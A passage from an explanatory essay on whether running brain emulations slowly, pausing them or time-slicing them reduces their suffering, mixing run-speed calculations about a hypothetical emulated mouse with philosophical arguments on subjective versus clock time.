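# Slowed, paused and time-sliced runs of brain emulations as welfare measures

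## What are slowed, paused and time-sliced runs?

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet built a faithful one, even of a worm. If someone does, it might have experiences, possibly including pain. Its operators could also control it in ways that no one can control a living animal. They could run it at a hundredth of its natural speed, stop it for a month and resume from the same instant, or run it for a minute at a time. These controls might reduce the emulation's suffering, or they might only spread the same suffering over more hours of laboratory time and perhaps give someone time to notice it.

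### How an emulation runs

In 2014, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg described the basic method of brain emulation, in a passage quoted in *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022). Researchers would scan the structure of one brain at some chosen resolution, then write a software model of its physiology so faithful that the running program has "an internal causal structure that is essentially the same as the original brain".

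The causal structure is what separates an emulation from a good imitation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve the word "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outputs by whatever means, and "emulation" for one that matches them by implementing the same internal dynamics, at a stated level of biophysical detail. Their illustration is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may catch the writer's style very well. But if someone asks it about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely produce a plausible invention, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory itself or report that there was none. The same goes for pain. A program can imitate a yelp with nothing behind it, while an emulation reproduces whatever process led the animal to yelp. (Everyday usage is looser, and most of the models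 below go by the name of simulations.)

The state of a running emulation at any moment is a long list of numbers: the voltage across each stretch of each neuron's membrane, the strength of each synapse (the junction where one neuron acts on another), the levels of whatever chemicals the modellers included, and the posture of a virtual body. The program applies a fixed rule to this state and the current sensory input to calculate the state one time step later, then repeats. The modeller chooses the length of the step. A nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, so Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* requires a timing precision of milliseconds or less for an emulation to count as faithful.

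In a hypothetical case, a laboratory puts an emulated mouse, with a virtual body in a virtual cage, through a test that would distress a living mouse. The test lasts 10 minutes in simulated time. The program advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so the test takes 6 million updates.

Those 10 minutes are *simulated time*, the time that passes inside the emulation, counted in its own steps. *Wall-clock time* is the time that passes in the laboratory. The *run speed*, s, is the number of simulated seconds per wall-clock second. At speed 1, the test takes 10 minutes of wall-clock time, as it would with a living mouse. At speed 0.01, the same 6 million updates take 16 hours and 40 minutes. Any run at a speed below 1 is a *slowed run*.

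A *pause* is a halt in which the operators keep the state unchanged and the computer calculates no updates. If they also write a complete copy of the state to disk, they have a *saved state*, from which they can restart the emulation any number of times, on the same machine or another. Schons estimates that a digital neuron and its synapses take up between 1 and 100 kilobytes. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so a saved state of a mouse emulation would take up between 70 gigabytes and 7 terabytes, which would fit on one large hard drive.

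In a *time-sliced run* the operators divide the run into short episodes. What happens to the mouse depends on where each episode begins. Suppose the laboratory splits the test into ten episodes of one simulated minute. If each episode continues where the last one stopped, the mouse goes through all ten minutes in order, with gaps in between. If the operators reload the same saved state before every episode, the computer still performs 6 million updates, but it simulates the first minute ten times and never simulates the other nine.

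### Slowing is pausing in small pieces

Slowing and pausing look like different interventions, one gentle and one abrupt. On an ordinary digital computer they are one operation at different grains.

Put the mouse on a machine that can just manage speed 1, so that each update takes 0.1 milliseconds to compute. To bring the speed down to 0.01, the operators can make the machine wait for 9.9 milliseconds after every update. In general, if a step covers d of simulated time, takes c of wall-clock time to compute, and the machine then waits for w, the run speed is

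s = d / (c + w).

If d and c are both 0.1 milliseconds and w is 9.9 milliseconds, s is 0.01. During each wait, the state stays unchanged and the computer calculates no update, so each wait is a pause. The slowed test is therefore a full-speed test with about 6 million tiny pauses, totaling 16 hours and 30 minutes.

The operators could divide those 16 and a half hours in other ways. They could let the machine compute 1,000 updates in a row and then wait 9.9 seconds, so that the mouse would go through a tenth of a second at its natural pace before each pause. Or they could run the first five minutes in the afternoon and the other five the next morning. Each schedule has the same average speed, the same finishing time and the same 6 million states in the same order. Nothing in the emulation's memory or behaviour could reveal which schedule the operators had picked.

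Engineers can also slow a run by lowering the processor's clock speed. This is the same operation at a lower level, because a digital processor changes its stored values when its clock ticks, and a slower clock holds each set of values for longer.

The equivalence holds only if the virtual cage slows down along with the mouse. If the laboratory connected the emulation to a live camera instead, a mouse at speed 0.01 would receive images of a room where everything moved a hundred times too fast, and its states would soon differ from those of the full-speed run. The computer also has to be digital, because voltages in analogue hardware change continuously and there are no clock ticks to space further apart.

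A third complication matters more, because it applies to every large brain model so far. When a machine runs slowly because the model is too big for it, its processors spend the whole 10 milliseconds between updates working through the neurons in batches and passing the results around. In the formula, c is large and w is zero. The finished states still appear in the same order, further apart in time. But someone who thinks consciousness depends on the physical activity inside the machine, and not only on the sequence of finished states, could reasonably treat a busy slow run differently from one slowed by idle waits.

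Even so, given the equivalence, anyone who thinks that speed 0.01 makes the mouse's distress milder, but that a single overnight halt makes no difference, has to say how long a halt must be before the effect disappears.

### What existing models cover and how fast they run

As of late 2025 there were models covering the whole brains of worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies. The worm, *C. elegans*, has about 300 neurons, and the other two have on the order of 100,000 each. A model can cover the whole brain and still reproduce little of what the animal does. Schons judges the behaviour of the worm models to be limited and often inaccurate. For the fly, a group at Berkeley took the complete wiring diagram of about 140,000 neurons, fed simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons and obtained activity that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But their simulated fly does not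 fly, learn or court, and Schons notes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere with the feeding response.

Emulations of mammals are much further off. The largest piece of rodent brain imaged for its wiring measures about one cubic millimetre, so every rodent model relies on assumptions about which neuron connects to which. Most of these models cover one brain region or less. For example, one from 2020 includes about 52,000 neurons of the mouse's visual cortex.

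A big advance came in November 2025, when the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo and the Allen Institute in Seattle announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation has almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's work on the project, told GeekWire that the model represents each neuron as a branching tree of hundreds of compartments, and that one simulated second took at most 32 seconds to compute, which is a run speed of about 0.03.

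The Fugaku cortex is still not an emulation of a mouse. The researchers built it from reference databases of cell types and connections, not from one animal's wiring, and about 60 million of a mouse's 70 million neurons lie outside the cortex. Arkhipov himself says that the model's synapses do not change with experience, its sensory input is crude, and it leaves out neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin, which alter how whole populations of neurons respond. With fixed synapses, the model cannot form lasting memories, and neuromodulators are heavily involved in pain and fear in living animals. The model is therefore unlikely to suffer, although no existing test could settle whether it does.

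At human scale, the nearest thing to an emulation is a 2024 run at Fudan University in China. It simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 GPUs (the processors that also train AI models) at 1/120 of natural speed, so about five minutes of biological time took ten hours of computing. To make the run possible, the researchers gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's own brain, at a resolution a million times too coarse to show a single cell. Schons estimates that a mouse brain made of the simplest possible neurons needs about 20 GPUs today, and that a human brain needs about 20,000 and would still run slowly. He thinks a first human emulation is likely within a few decades, but not within a few years.

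The invented mouse test would take the following times at these speeds, if a whole-mouse emulation could reach them:

| Run speed | Wall-clock time per step | Wall-clock time for the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (living mouse) | 0.1 ms | 10 minutes |
| 1/32 (Fugaku mouse cortex) | 3.2 ms | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| 0.01 (the slowed run of the example) | 10 ms | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| 1/120 (Fudan human-scale run) | 12 ms | 20 hours |
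| 1/1,000 | 100 ms | nearly 7 days |

The last row is realistic. Arkhipov says that very detailed simulations, even ones much smaller than his, commonly run thousands of times slower than the tissue they model.

Hardware accounts for all of this slowness. At every step, impulses from neurons on one chip must reach their targets on other chips before the next update can begin, and sending them takes longer than computing the update. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the bandwidth between processors as the main bottlenecks for mammal-sized models, ahead of raw computing power. Engineers are working to remove the delay, and no one chose speeds of 1/32 or 1/120 for the sake of the thing simulated.

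For now, a welfare rule limiting speed would restrict researchers very little. A cap at 0.01 would not have affected the Fudan run and would have made the Fugaku run take about three times as long. The rule would restrict researchers more once machines could run a mouse brain at speed 1 or above, and someone might also use those machines to run a mouse emulation complete enough to raise welfare concerns.

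### Why anyone plans for an emulation's welfare

Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave ethics and consciousness out of their survey. The case for considering welfare in advance comes largely from Sandberg (2014), whose *Ethics of brain emulations* holds that the moral status of emulated animals is uncertain and proposes a "principle of analogy" for judging how people treat them. He advises assuming that an emulation may have "the same mental properties" as the brain it copies, and treating it accordingly (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). If a procedure would be cruel to a mouse, the laboratory should treat it as possibly cruel to the emulated mouse. The publisher's announcement of the paper, *Can software suffer?* (2014), reports his conclusion that modellers urgently need to guard against suffering in software.

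This is a rule for acting under ignorance, and Sandberg openly states what must be true for emulation to work. Chomanski quotes his list, which includes physicalism (the mind is entirely physical), functionalism (a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, in any material) and non-organicism (a mind does not need living tissue). Some people find these assumptions close to obvious. Tyler Bancroft argued in 2013 that we have to take the possibility of a conscious simulation seriously, because brain cells obey physical laws, mathematics can represent those laws to any precision, and a computer can solve the equations. This seems to support the possibility, but not much more. A computer can solve a storm's equations without getting wet, and the dispute is about whether solving a brain's equations would produce pain or only describe it.

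Eric Mandelbaum, whose 2022 criticisms Chomanski also reports, thinks the assumptions face serious problems. He suggests, for example, that consciousness might arise from the way neurons' specific material converts information between electrical and chemical form. An emulation that copied only when each neuron fires would then behave like the mouse but feel nothing. To have a chance of producing experience, modellers would need to copy the brain in far finer detail than proponents of emulation expect.

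Sandberg's proposal still holds despite this objection, because it requires only a live possibility, and Mandelbaum's alternative is a possibility too. Caution is attractive because erring in the other direction could go very badly. Chomanski summarises a worry he finds in Thomas Metzinger, John Basl and Sander Beckers that researchers might create suffering on an enormous scale without being able to tell, and so have no reason to stop. Metzinger proposes banning research into artificial consciousness. Basl prefers milder safeguards, and notes that no oversight body protects the subjects of such research the way committees protect laboratory animals.

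Slowing, pausing and time-slicing are among the milder safeguards, and they depend on the same outside control that makes emulations vulnerable. Sandberg observes that anyone with access to the system can erase or alter an emulation's data and mental states, and that the emulation may have no control over the hardware it needs to survive. That access also lets someone stop an emulated mouse's distress between one step of the simulation and the next.

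Under the principle of analogy, the mouse test at speed 1 should be treated like the same test on a living mouse. The principle gives much less guidance at speed 0.01, because there is no comparable living mouse. Anaesthesia quiets part of an animal's brain while its heart keeps beating and its wounds keep healing, but nobody can pause all of a living animal's bodily processes for 9.9 of every 10 milliseconds.

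## Does running an emulation more slowly reduce how much it suffers?

The best-known discussion of a mind's running speed is in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, and it concerns a fast mind. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) imagine an upload, their word for an emulated person or animal, that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain and watches the world through a video camera. When somebody drops a coffee mug, the upload finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails while the mug falls. One second on the laboratory's clock is about 17 minutes for the upload. An upload running at speed 0.01 would instead have too little time to see the mug fall, because the 0.4 seconds or so that a mug takes to fall from a table would be 4 milliseconds for the upload.

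Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether to use calendar time or subjective time when the length of an experience matters morally. Suppose an upload runs a thousand times as fast as a human brain, and a court sentences it to four years in prison. If the court means calendar years, the upload will experience four thousand years in prison. If it means subjective years, the sentence will be over in about a day and a half. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also ask whether relieving a fast mind's pain is more urgent than relieving a human's, since the fast mind experiences a longer period of pain during each second of delay.

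Bostrom and Yudkowsky's "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" proposes a Principle of Subjective Rate of Time. When the duration of an experience has "basic normative significance", "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". The word "basic" restricts the principle to cases where duration matters in itself. By contrast, when a prison sentence serves to keep a dangerous person away from others, calendar years are the right measure for that purpose. The length of a pain surely matters in itself, if the length of anything does. Under the principle, the emulated mouse's test contains ten subjective minutes of distress whether it runs at speed 1 or speed 0.01.

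Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that they are not arguing for the principle. Others have argued for it, some on internet forums and blogs.

### Running slowly is different from time dragging

Bostrom and Yudkowsky warn against likening a slowed emulation to a person for whom ten minutes feel like an hour. People often misjudge time, for example by believing that it is one o'clock when it is a quarter past two. A stimulant may make someone's thoughts race, so that more time seems to have passed than has. But even in a brain on cocaine, they think, the basic neural computations probably run at about their usual speed. The drug makes the brain move faster from one thought to the next, spending less time on each.

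If the operators give the mouse emulation a simulated dose of a stimulant, they change the numbers in its state. Its neurons fire in a different pattern, and whatever the mouse uses to judge time may run ahead, although the ten-minute test still takes 6 million updates. If the operators slow the run instead, the emulation computes the same numbers, only later by the laboratory's clock. A mouse that had learned to expect food after ten minutes would go to its virtual feeder after ten simulated minutes at either speed.

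So the test does not feel longer to the slowed mouse, and the mouse's experience is not dulled either. Either effect would be a change in its experience, which on any ordinary account of the brain would require a change in its brain states, and slowing the run leaves those states the same.

### The same computation at any speed

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's essay was already circulating in 2011, when Brian Tomasik, who writes about the suffering of animals and software, quoted it to a forum of utilitarians. In the thread, Tomasik (2011), in *Sentience and clock speed*, asked whether animals also differ in their subjective rate of time. Five months later, Pablo Stafforini replied with an argument addressed to hedonistic utilitarians, who hold that pleasure and pain are the only things that matter in themselves. In steps, it runs as follows:

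1. The amount of pain in a run depends only on which computation the machine carries out.
2. A slowed run carries out the same computation as a full-speed run.
3. Therefore the two runs contain the same amount of pain.

Stafforini concluded that speed changes only the "density of experience". At speed 1, each minute of wall-clock time contains a minute of the mouse's distress. At speed 0.01, each minute contains 0.6 seconds of it, but the test lasts 1,000 minutes, so the total is 600 seconds either way. (Stafforini's post describes speed as changing the "subjective duration" of the experience. In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's terms, the subjective duration stays fixed and the wall-clock duration changes.)

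Tomasik agreed. If the happiness algorithm takes 20 steps, he wrote, then running those 20 steps matters equally however quickly the machine runs them. It would be a mistake to conclude that steps are the thing to count. A modeller who shortened the mouse's time step from 0.1 to 0.05 milliseconds would double the number of updates to 12 million, yet the mouse would go through the same ten minutes, in slightly finer detail. The better unit is the simulated second. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, give the corresponding formula, in which subjective duration is wall-clock time multiplied by the speed of computation:

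D = s × T.

They add that running the same computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience. They put forward all their propositions "very tentatively" and give no argument for this one.

The second step of Stafforini's argument holds as long as the virtual cage slows down along with the mouse. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the first step, which claims more than the functionalism that Sandberg lists among the assumptions of emulation. A functionalist can accept that timing is part of the causal role that makes a state pain. Pain makes an animal pull its paw off a hot plate within a fraction of a second, and a state that took a minute to do so might not count as pain. The slowed mouse still meets this condition, because it pulls its paw off the virtual plate within the same fraction of a simulated second. To reject the first step, someone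 has to hold that timing measured by a clock outside the simulation also matters.

One thought experiment suggests that running an emulation more slowly doesn't change how much it suffers. Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), states the argument more carefully than its supporters usually do, although he goes on to reject it. Tiny probes record all the neural activity of a woman called Simone throughout her life. People then use the recordings to simulate her whole life several times on hardware running at different speeds. One run finishes in less than an hour and another takes decades. Simone has the same experiences in the same order in every run, and she could never tell which run she was in. Many people conclude that, as far as her feelings go, all these lives are equally good or bad. The simplest explanation would be that what matters is how long a feeling lasts for Simone,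 not how long it lasts by the laboratory's clock.

This is an inference to the best explanation, so it can be no stronger than the judgment that the lives are equal. According to Mogensen, neither Simone's inability to tell the runs apart nor the fact that both runs perform the same computation establishes that the lives are equal.

A commenter on *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's plain summary of his paper, defended the verdict by appealing to how the hardware works. When engineers lower a processor's clock speed, signals still cross the chip as fast as before, but the delay between bursts of signals grows. The commenter compared this delay to a period of unconsciousness, which in itself makes nobody's life better or worse.

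Unlike Stafforini's version, this one can persuade someone who thinks that pain depends on physical activity in the machine, because idle waits add gaps to that activity but remove none of it. The argument does not cover the Fudan and Fugaku simulations, because their processors were busy throughout. For runs like those, the defender has to rely on the claim that only the computation matters.

### Why the longer pain still seems worse

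Sixteen hours and 40 minutes of distress sounds much worse than ten minutes, even after one has followed the argument. Vacchablogga, a blogger who accepts the argument's conclusion, tries to explain why in the short essay *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020). The essay compares five minutes of pain with ten minutes of the same pain during which time subjectively passes twice as fast. Vacchablogga calls people who think the ten-minute pain is worse "objectivists" and people who think the two are equally bad "subjectivists". The subjectivist case depends on the principle that two experiences have the same value in themselves if they feel exactly alike.

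The blogger has a lingering feeling that the ten-minute pain is worse, and traces it to a way of counting. If we describe a five-minute pain as 300 one-second pains, the ten-minute pain becomes 600, which must be worse because more pain is worse than less. But more pain is worse only when all else is equal, and the subjective rate of time differs between the two cases. Objectivists and subjectivists disagree about whether that difference matters, so the argument is circular.

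I think this reply works as a defence because it removes one reason to believe the longer pain is worse, but it gives no reason to believe the two pains are equally bad. To show that, the blogger needs the principle about experiences that are exactly alike, and an objectivist can say that pains must also match in actual length to be exactly alike. The blogger also blurs Bostrom and Yudkowsky's distinction, noting that agonising times seem to last longest and enjoyable ones shortest, and inferring that subjectivism supports pessimism about life. That observation concerns time dragging, where the person's brain is in a different condition. The slowed mouse is a cleaner case for the subjectivist, since all of its states are the same.

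The philosopher Alexander Pruss describes a similar puzzle in *Slowing down pleasures and pains, once again* (2020). If the video game Asteroids and his brain slowed down together, he writes, his fun would be spread over a longer time but add up to the same amount. Yet ten minutes of a steady pleasure is obviously worth about twice as much as five, and slowing someone's life to half speed can turn five minutes into ten.

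*Pleasure and pain are discrete* (Pruss 2016), an earlier post, sharpens the difficulty with an example. Alice lives for one hour and feels an unchanging pleasure. Bob lives for two hours and has Alice's hour twice over. Chuck has the same stream of experience as Bob at double speed, so he lives for one hour. If speed makes no difference, Chuck's life contains as much pleasure as Bob's, which is twice as much as Alice's. But Alice and Chuck both live for one hour, and every moment of it feels the same to both of them. Something other than how each moment feels would have to make Chuck's hour contain twice as much pleasure as Alice's. Pruss's answer was that pleasure and pain come in separate units, so Chuck can fit more of them into his hour.

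In 2020 Pruss proposed a toy model of such units. In this model, the brain has something like a processor's clock, whose voltage repeatedly drops from high to low, and a pain occurs whenever a drop coincides with a certain other brain state. Slowing the brain makes each drop take longer but doesn't change the number of drops. A five-minute pain slowed to ten minutes therefore contains as many drops as it did before, which is half as many as an ordinary ten-minute pain. On this model, nobody is ever in pain at a single instant, because a drop takes time, and Pruss admits that this will bother philosophers who think that only the present exists.

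It is doubtful that brains have a clock like this. Tomasik searched for evidence in 2013 and found little, apart from a study of 274 cells in the cerebellums of four monkeys that detected no clock-like signal. But the case for measuring suffering in subjective time doesn't require such a clock. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that the subjective rate of time hardly varies in ordinary life, so a pain that lasts twice as long in physical time also lasts twice as long for the sufferer. People learned that longer pains are worse from cases in which both durations increased together, so those cases can't show which one made the pain worse.

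### The argument from relativity

A forum member called DanielLC made a different argument in Tomasik's thread. According to special relativity, observers moving relative to one another can disagree about how much time passes between two events. One observer might therefore measure an emulation as running faster than a human brain, while another measures it as running slower. Both will calculate the same total welfare if it depends on subjective time, but if it depends on objective time, the total will vary with who is measuring, which seems absurd.

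Suppose the laboratory puts its computer on a spaceship travelling at 87 per cent of the speed of light relative to Earth and runs the mouse test at speed 1. The test takes ten minutes as measured on the ship and twenty as measured from Earth. It would be strange if the mouse suffered twice as much relative to Earth as relative to the ship.

Tomasik replied that the contrast between machines and humans had nothing to do with relativity, because one could ask the same question about two humans. He still agreed with DanielLC's conclusion, since he thought time matters only because of what a brain can do in it.

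The argument fails if a pain's duration is measured, as Mogensen measures it, by its *proper time*, the time shown by an ideal clock that travels with the sufferer. All observers agree on what that clock shows, so the spaceship test lasts ten minutes for everybody. Even *The subject in subjective time*, a later essay that favours subjective time for adding up wellbeing, defends objective time against the objection from relativity. Proper time also doesn't support the claim that slowing is harmless. A clock beside the slowed computer in the laboratory shows 16 hours and 40 minutes, and all observers agree on that reading too, however they are moving.

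### A fixed test and a fixed amount of machine time

If subjective time is the right measure, speed greatly affects how much welfare a machine can produce in an hour. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire. They expect that, given enough hardware, digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people. Such a mind could live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, and Shulman and Bostrom think its gain from a longer life should be measured in subjective years. They list speed among the ways a digital mind might become a "super-beneficiary", a being that turns resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than humans do.

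Shulman and Bostrom give little support for measuring an emulation's welfare by multiplying duration by speed. They write that this "seems" correct and cite Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who had declined to argue for it. If they are right, the multiplication also applies to pain, so an hour of wall-clock time at speed 1,000 could contain about six weeks of agony. Shulman and Bostrom want any widely acceptable policy to limit the "ultra-efficient production of disvalue".

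Slowing an emulation reduces its suffering per hour, but whether it reduces the total depends on what the laboratory holds fixed. If the researchers need one complete ten-minute test, however long it takes to run, slowing the emulation spreads the same suffering over more time. If they have ten hours on the computer and repeat the test until their time runs out, a slower emulation goes through fewer tests and suffers less in total.

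| What the laboratory holds fixed | Run speed | Wall-clock time | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complete test | 1 | 10 minutes | 600 seconds |
| One complete test | 0.01 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 600 seconds |
| Ten hours of machine time | 1 | 10 hours | 36,000 seconds |
| Ten hours of machine time | 0.01 | 10 hours | 360 seconds |

Slowing the emulation doesn't change the total simulated time if the laboratory runs a fixed test, but slowing it to speed 0.01 cuts that time by 99 per cent if the machine time is fixed. In ten hours of machine time, the laboratory completes 60 ten-minute tests at speed 1, but only the first six minutes of one test at speed 0.01. If the mouse is in distress throughout and each repetition counts in full, its suffering also falls by 99 per cent, though it is disputable whether repetitions count in full when every test restarts from the same saved state.

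The benefit comes from simulating less of the mouse's experience, not from the slowness itself. The laboratory could have spared the mouse just as much suffering by running it at full speed for six minutes and then switching the computer off. It would lose the whole benefit if it ran 100 slowed copies side by side to make up for the low speed.

Most experiments are closer to a test of fixed simulated length, because a researcher who wants to know how a mouse responds over ten minutes must simulate all ten. A fixed amount of machine time is more realistic for an emulation that the laboratory runs around the clock until its funding ends. In that case, slowing the emulation means the mouse has less enjoyment as well as less suffering. If most of its simulated life is pleasant, a lower speed could leave it worse off overall.

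Counting simulated seconds is therefore still too crude. Tomasik holds that the morally important part of a brain's computation is the part that makes it aware of its own emotions as good or bad, so seconds in which the mouse sleeps dreamlessly or eats contentedly add nothing to its suffering. If the test distresses the mouse only during the last four minutes, the complete test contains 240 seconds of distress at any speed. The ten-hour run at speed 0.01 contains none, because it ends after six simulated minutes, before the distress begins. If the distress came in the first four minutes instead, the same slowed run would contain all 240 seconds of it.

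Comparing species by this count is harder. Tomasik cites Jan Karbowski's theoretical estimates that neurons fire 6.18 times a second on average in a mouse and 1.68 times in a human, so a mouse might experience more per second. Tomasik doubts that firing rates are a good guide to this. The difference between species doesn't affect a comparison of two runs of the same mouse.

If the same-computation argument is right, experimenters can reduce suffering by reducing the number of simulated seconds the emulation spends in a bad state, or by making that state less bad. Shortening the distressing part of the test from four simulated minutes to two would halve those seconds at any speed. Running the full test more slowly would still put the emulation through all 240 seconds.

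## Could the wall-clock length of a pain matter in itself?

The same-computation argument depends on the assumption that only the computation determines how much pain a run contains. The fullest case against relying on that assumption is "Welfare and Felt Duration" (Mogensen 2025, *Noûs*). Mogensen denies that, when two pains are equally intense and last equally long by the clock, one is worse because it feels longer. He doesn't try to prove that clock time counts instead. He wrote when introducing an earlier version in 2023 that the clock-time view is much more plausible than it looks at first. He also gave some credence to the idea that neither kind of duration matters fundamentally.

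If clock time counts, slowing an emulation could do harm, because the mouse's test would contain a hundred times as much pain at speed 0.01 as at speed 1.

Mogensen answers the objection from relativity by defining clock time as the sufferer's proper time. *The subject in subjective time* argues that this doesn't make clock time one more kind of "time from one's own perspective", because even a stone, which has no experience of time, has a proper time.

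### What it is for a pain to feel longer

Suppose someone is in pain for six minutes but always believes it lasted five. Mogensen thinks she is surely no better off for her mistake. *Judged duration*, how long she believes the pain lasted, can't make the pain better or worse on its own. If subjective duration matters, it has to be *felt duration*, the conscious feel of time passing quickly or slowly.

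How fast time feels and how long an event feels do seem to be distinct. In experiments with sounds lasting up to half a minute, people's reports of how fast time was passing bore no relation to their estimates of how long the sounds lasted, though there was some relationship for longer durations. But felt duration is hard to measure. Psychologists whom Mogensen cites complain that people who report "fast time" often mean only that they looked at a clock and found it later than they expected.

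If how long an experience feels affects how much it matters, an hour of pain would outweigh an hour of equally intense pleasure, because time tends to pass more slowly for people in pain. This might explain why some philosophers think that pains are worse than pleasures are good.

If an emulation's whole world slows down with it, time will seem to the emulation to pass at the normal rate, as it presumably does for a hummingbird. Mogensen accepts this. To compare such different minds, he proposes finding out what changes in a person's mind when time seems to slow down, and then asking whether its normal level differs between minds. He considers two candidates for what changes.

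### Faster thoughts

A student was driving at 60 miles an hour when his steering failed. The car seemed to him to take five minutes to stop, but it took a few seconds. To explain such reports, the philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips propose that people think much faster than usual in an emergency, and that the outside world seems slow because they notice how little happens in it while they think. Mogensen calls this theory *cognitivism*.

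Mogensen finds it plausible that time seems to slow down because a person's thoughts, imaginings and memories move faster relative to outside events. But he sees no reason why this alone should make a pain worse. Racing thoughts may well make a pain worse by drawing attention to it or encouraging the sufferer to expect a catastrophe. In that case, Mogensen says, they probably make the pain more intense, and he is asking about pains of equal intensity.

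Cognitivism would also make it hard to compare a mouse with a person, or either with an unfamiliar kind of software, because we have no natural unit for amounts of thinking. Mogensen compares the problem to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

A mouse emulation has the same thoughts during the same virtual events at speed 1 and at speed 0.01, but in an hour of laboratory time the slowed mouse does a hundredth as much thinking. If cognitivism is right, that hour would presumably feel much shorter to the slowed mouse. Mogensen replies that this difference by itself gives no reason to count the hour's pain for less.

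### More frames per second

On the other theory, consciousness comes in separate frames, like a film. Carla Merino-Rajme, its clearest recent defender according to Mogensen, holds that an event feels longer the more frames a person's experience of it contains. Some vision experiments suggest that such frames exist. If each frame of pain is one unit of pain, a mind with twice as many frames per second suffers twice as much per second.

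Mogensen objects that consciousness could be continuous, even if ours isn't. A continuous mind has either no frames, uncountably many, or one unbroken frame. If it has only one, eight hours of pain are no worse for it than one second, which is absurd. The other two possibilities also make comparisons between minds nonsensical. So the number of frames can't be the basic measure of pain, and anyone who thinks it matters has to explain why.

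He can think of two explanations. One is that a mind with more frames picks up brief peaks of pain that a coarser mind would average out. Suppose a pain's badness is the square of its intensity. A moment at intensity 8 followed by a moment at 2 then has a badness of 64 + 4 = 68, while two moments at the average, 5, have a badness of 25 + 25 = 50. But this explanation doesn't cover a steady pain, which has no peaks, and it is only a guess that coarser minds average pain in this way.

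The second explanation is that people are unconscious between frames, too briefly to notice. If frames come faster and each one stays the same length, the gaps shrink and pain fills more of the time. Mogensen shows that this could make a pain only so much worse. Let each burst of pain last x milliseconds and each gap y milliseconds. Pain then fills a fraction x/(x + y) of the time. At most it can fill all of it, a fraction of 1, so the largest possible increase is

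1 ÷ [x/(x + y)] = (x + y)/x = 1 + y/x.

If bursts of pain and the gaps between them both last 50 milliseconds, increasing the frame rate can at most double how bad the pain is over the same stretch of clock time. For a fast emulation's pain to be a million times worse per hour than ours, each hour of our own pain would have to contain about 3.6 milliseconds of actual pain, with gaps making up the rest.

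*The subject in subjective time* credits a commenter, Michael St. Jules, with the point that the limit disappears if frames take no time. One would then count frames instead of adding up their lengths, and any number could fit into a second. The essay describes this as unlikely and gives a different reason to doubt the frame theory. If extra frames sped up someone's experience of a conversation but not the brain processes that carry it on, she could experience the end of the conversation before it happened.

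Mogensen points out that, even if there are gaps, the extra pain consists of extra clock time spent in pain. The explanation therefore supports measuring pain by the clock. His limit doesn't protect a slowed emulation either, because it applies to a fixed stretch of clock time and the slowed test takes a hundred times as long. If the bursts stretch along with the gaps, the mouse spends a hundred times as long in pain. If only the gaps stretch, the test contains the same number of bursts of the same length, so slowing doesn't change the time spent in pain. Mogensen knows of no reason to think that bursts keep their length when the frame rate changes.

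Someone who measures an emulation's suffering in simulated seconds can accept nearly all of this. In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, Bostrom says that by subjective time he means the amount of experience that has actually taken place, not how long an interval feels. For an emulation, that amount is proportional to the speed of the computer. Mogensen's two theories are about the feeling of duration, so rejecting them does not refute Bostrom's measure. The case of Simone tests that measure more directly.

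### Simone at two speeds

People use lifelong recordings of Simone's brain to re-run her life at different speeds. Mogensen assumes for the sake of argument that consciousness doesn't depend on the material of the brain, so every run creates a new person with Simone's experiences. He considers only the part of her welfare that depends on how her experiences feel. He grants that if this part is the same in every run, subjective duration is plausibly the right measure of it. He then argues against two reasons for thinking that it is the same.

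One reason to think wall-clock length doesn't matter in itself is that Simone, whose emulated life is run at different speeds, couldn't tell the runs apart. Checking this means comparing her experiences moment by moment, so we have to decide which moments to pair. Suppose one run takes 80 years and another takes 40 minutes. Twenty minutes after the start, Simone is a newborn in the first run and 40 years old in the second. If we pair moments by the clock, her experiences are very different. If we pair them by her age, they match perfectly, but we have already assumed that subjective time is the right measure. Mogensen admits that pairing by the clock also begs the question, in favor of clock time.

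Mogensen argues that indistinguishable pains can differ in badness, if pains count as indistinguishable whenever some way of pairing their moments makes the experiences match. The example is a very simple mind that exists for exactly one second, in steady pain, with no memory beyond the few milliseconds it needs to have an experience at all. A second mind is the same except that it exists for two seconds. Pairing each moment t of the shorter pain with the moment 2t of the longer one makes every pair match. The pains are therefore indistinguishable by this test, yet the two-second pain is surely worse. So Simone's inability to tell the runs apart doesn't show that her lives are equally good.

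This refutes the principle, but it is a much weaker objection to simulated time as a measure. If both minds are emulations running at speed 1 in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the longer pain takes 20,000 updates and the shorter one 10,000, and a defender of simulated time will agree that the longer pain is twice as bad. But if the longer pain is the shorter one run at half speed, both take 10,000 updates, and a defender will deny that the longer one is worse. The example seems so clear because we naturally imagine the first case.

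### Does the computational model leave something out?

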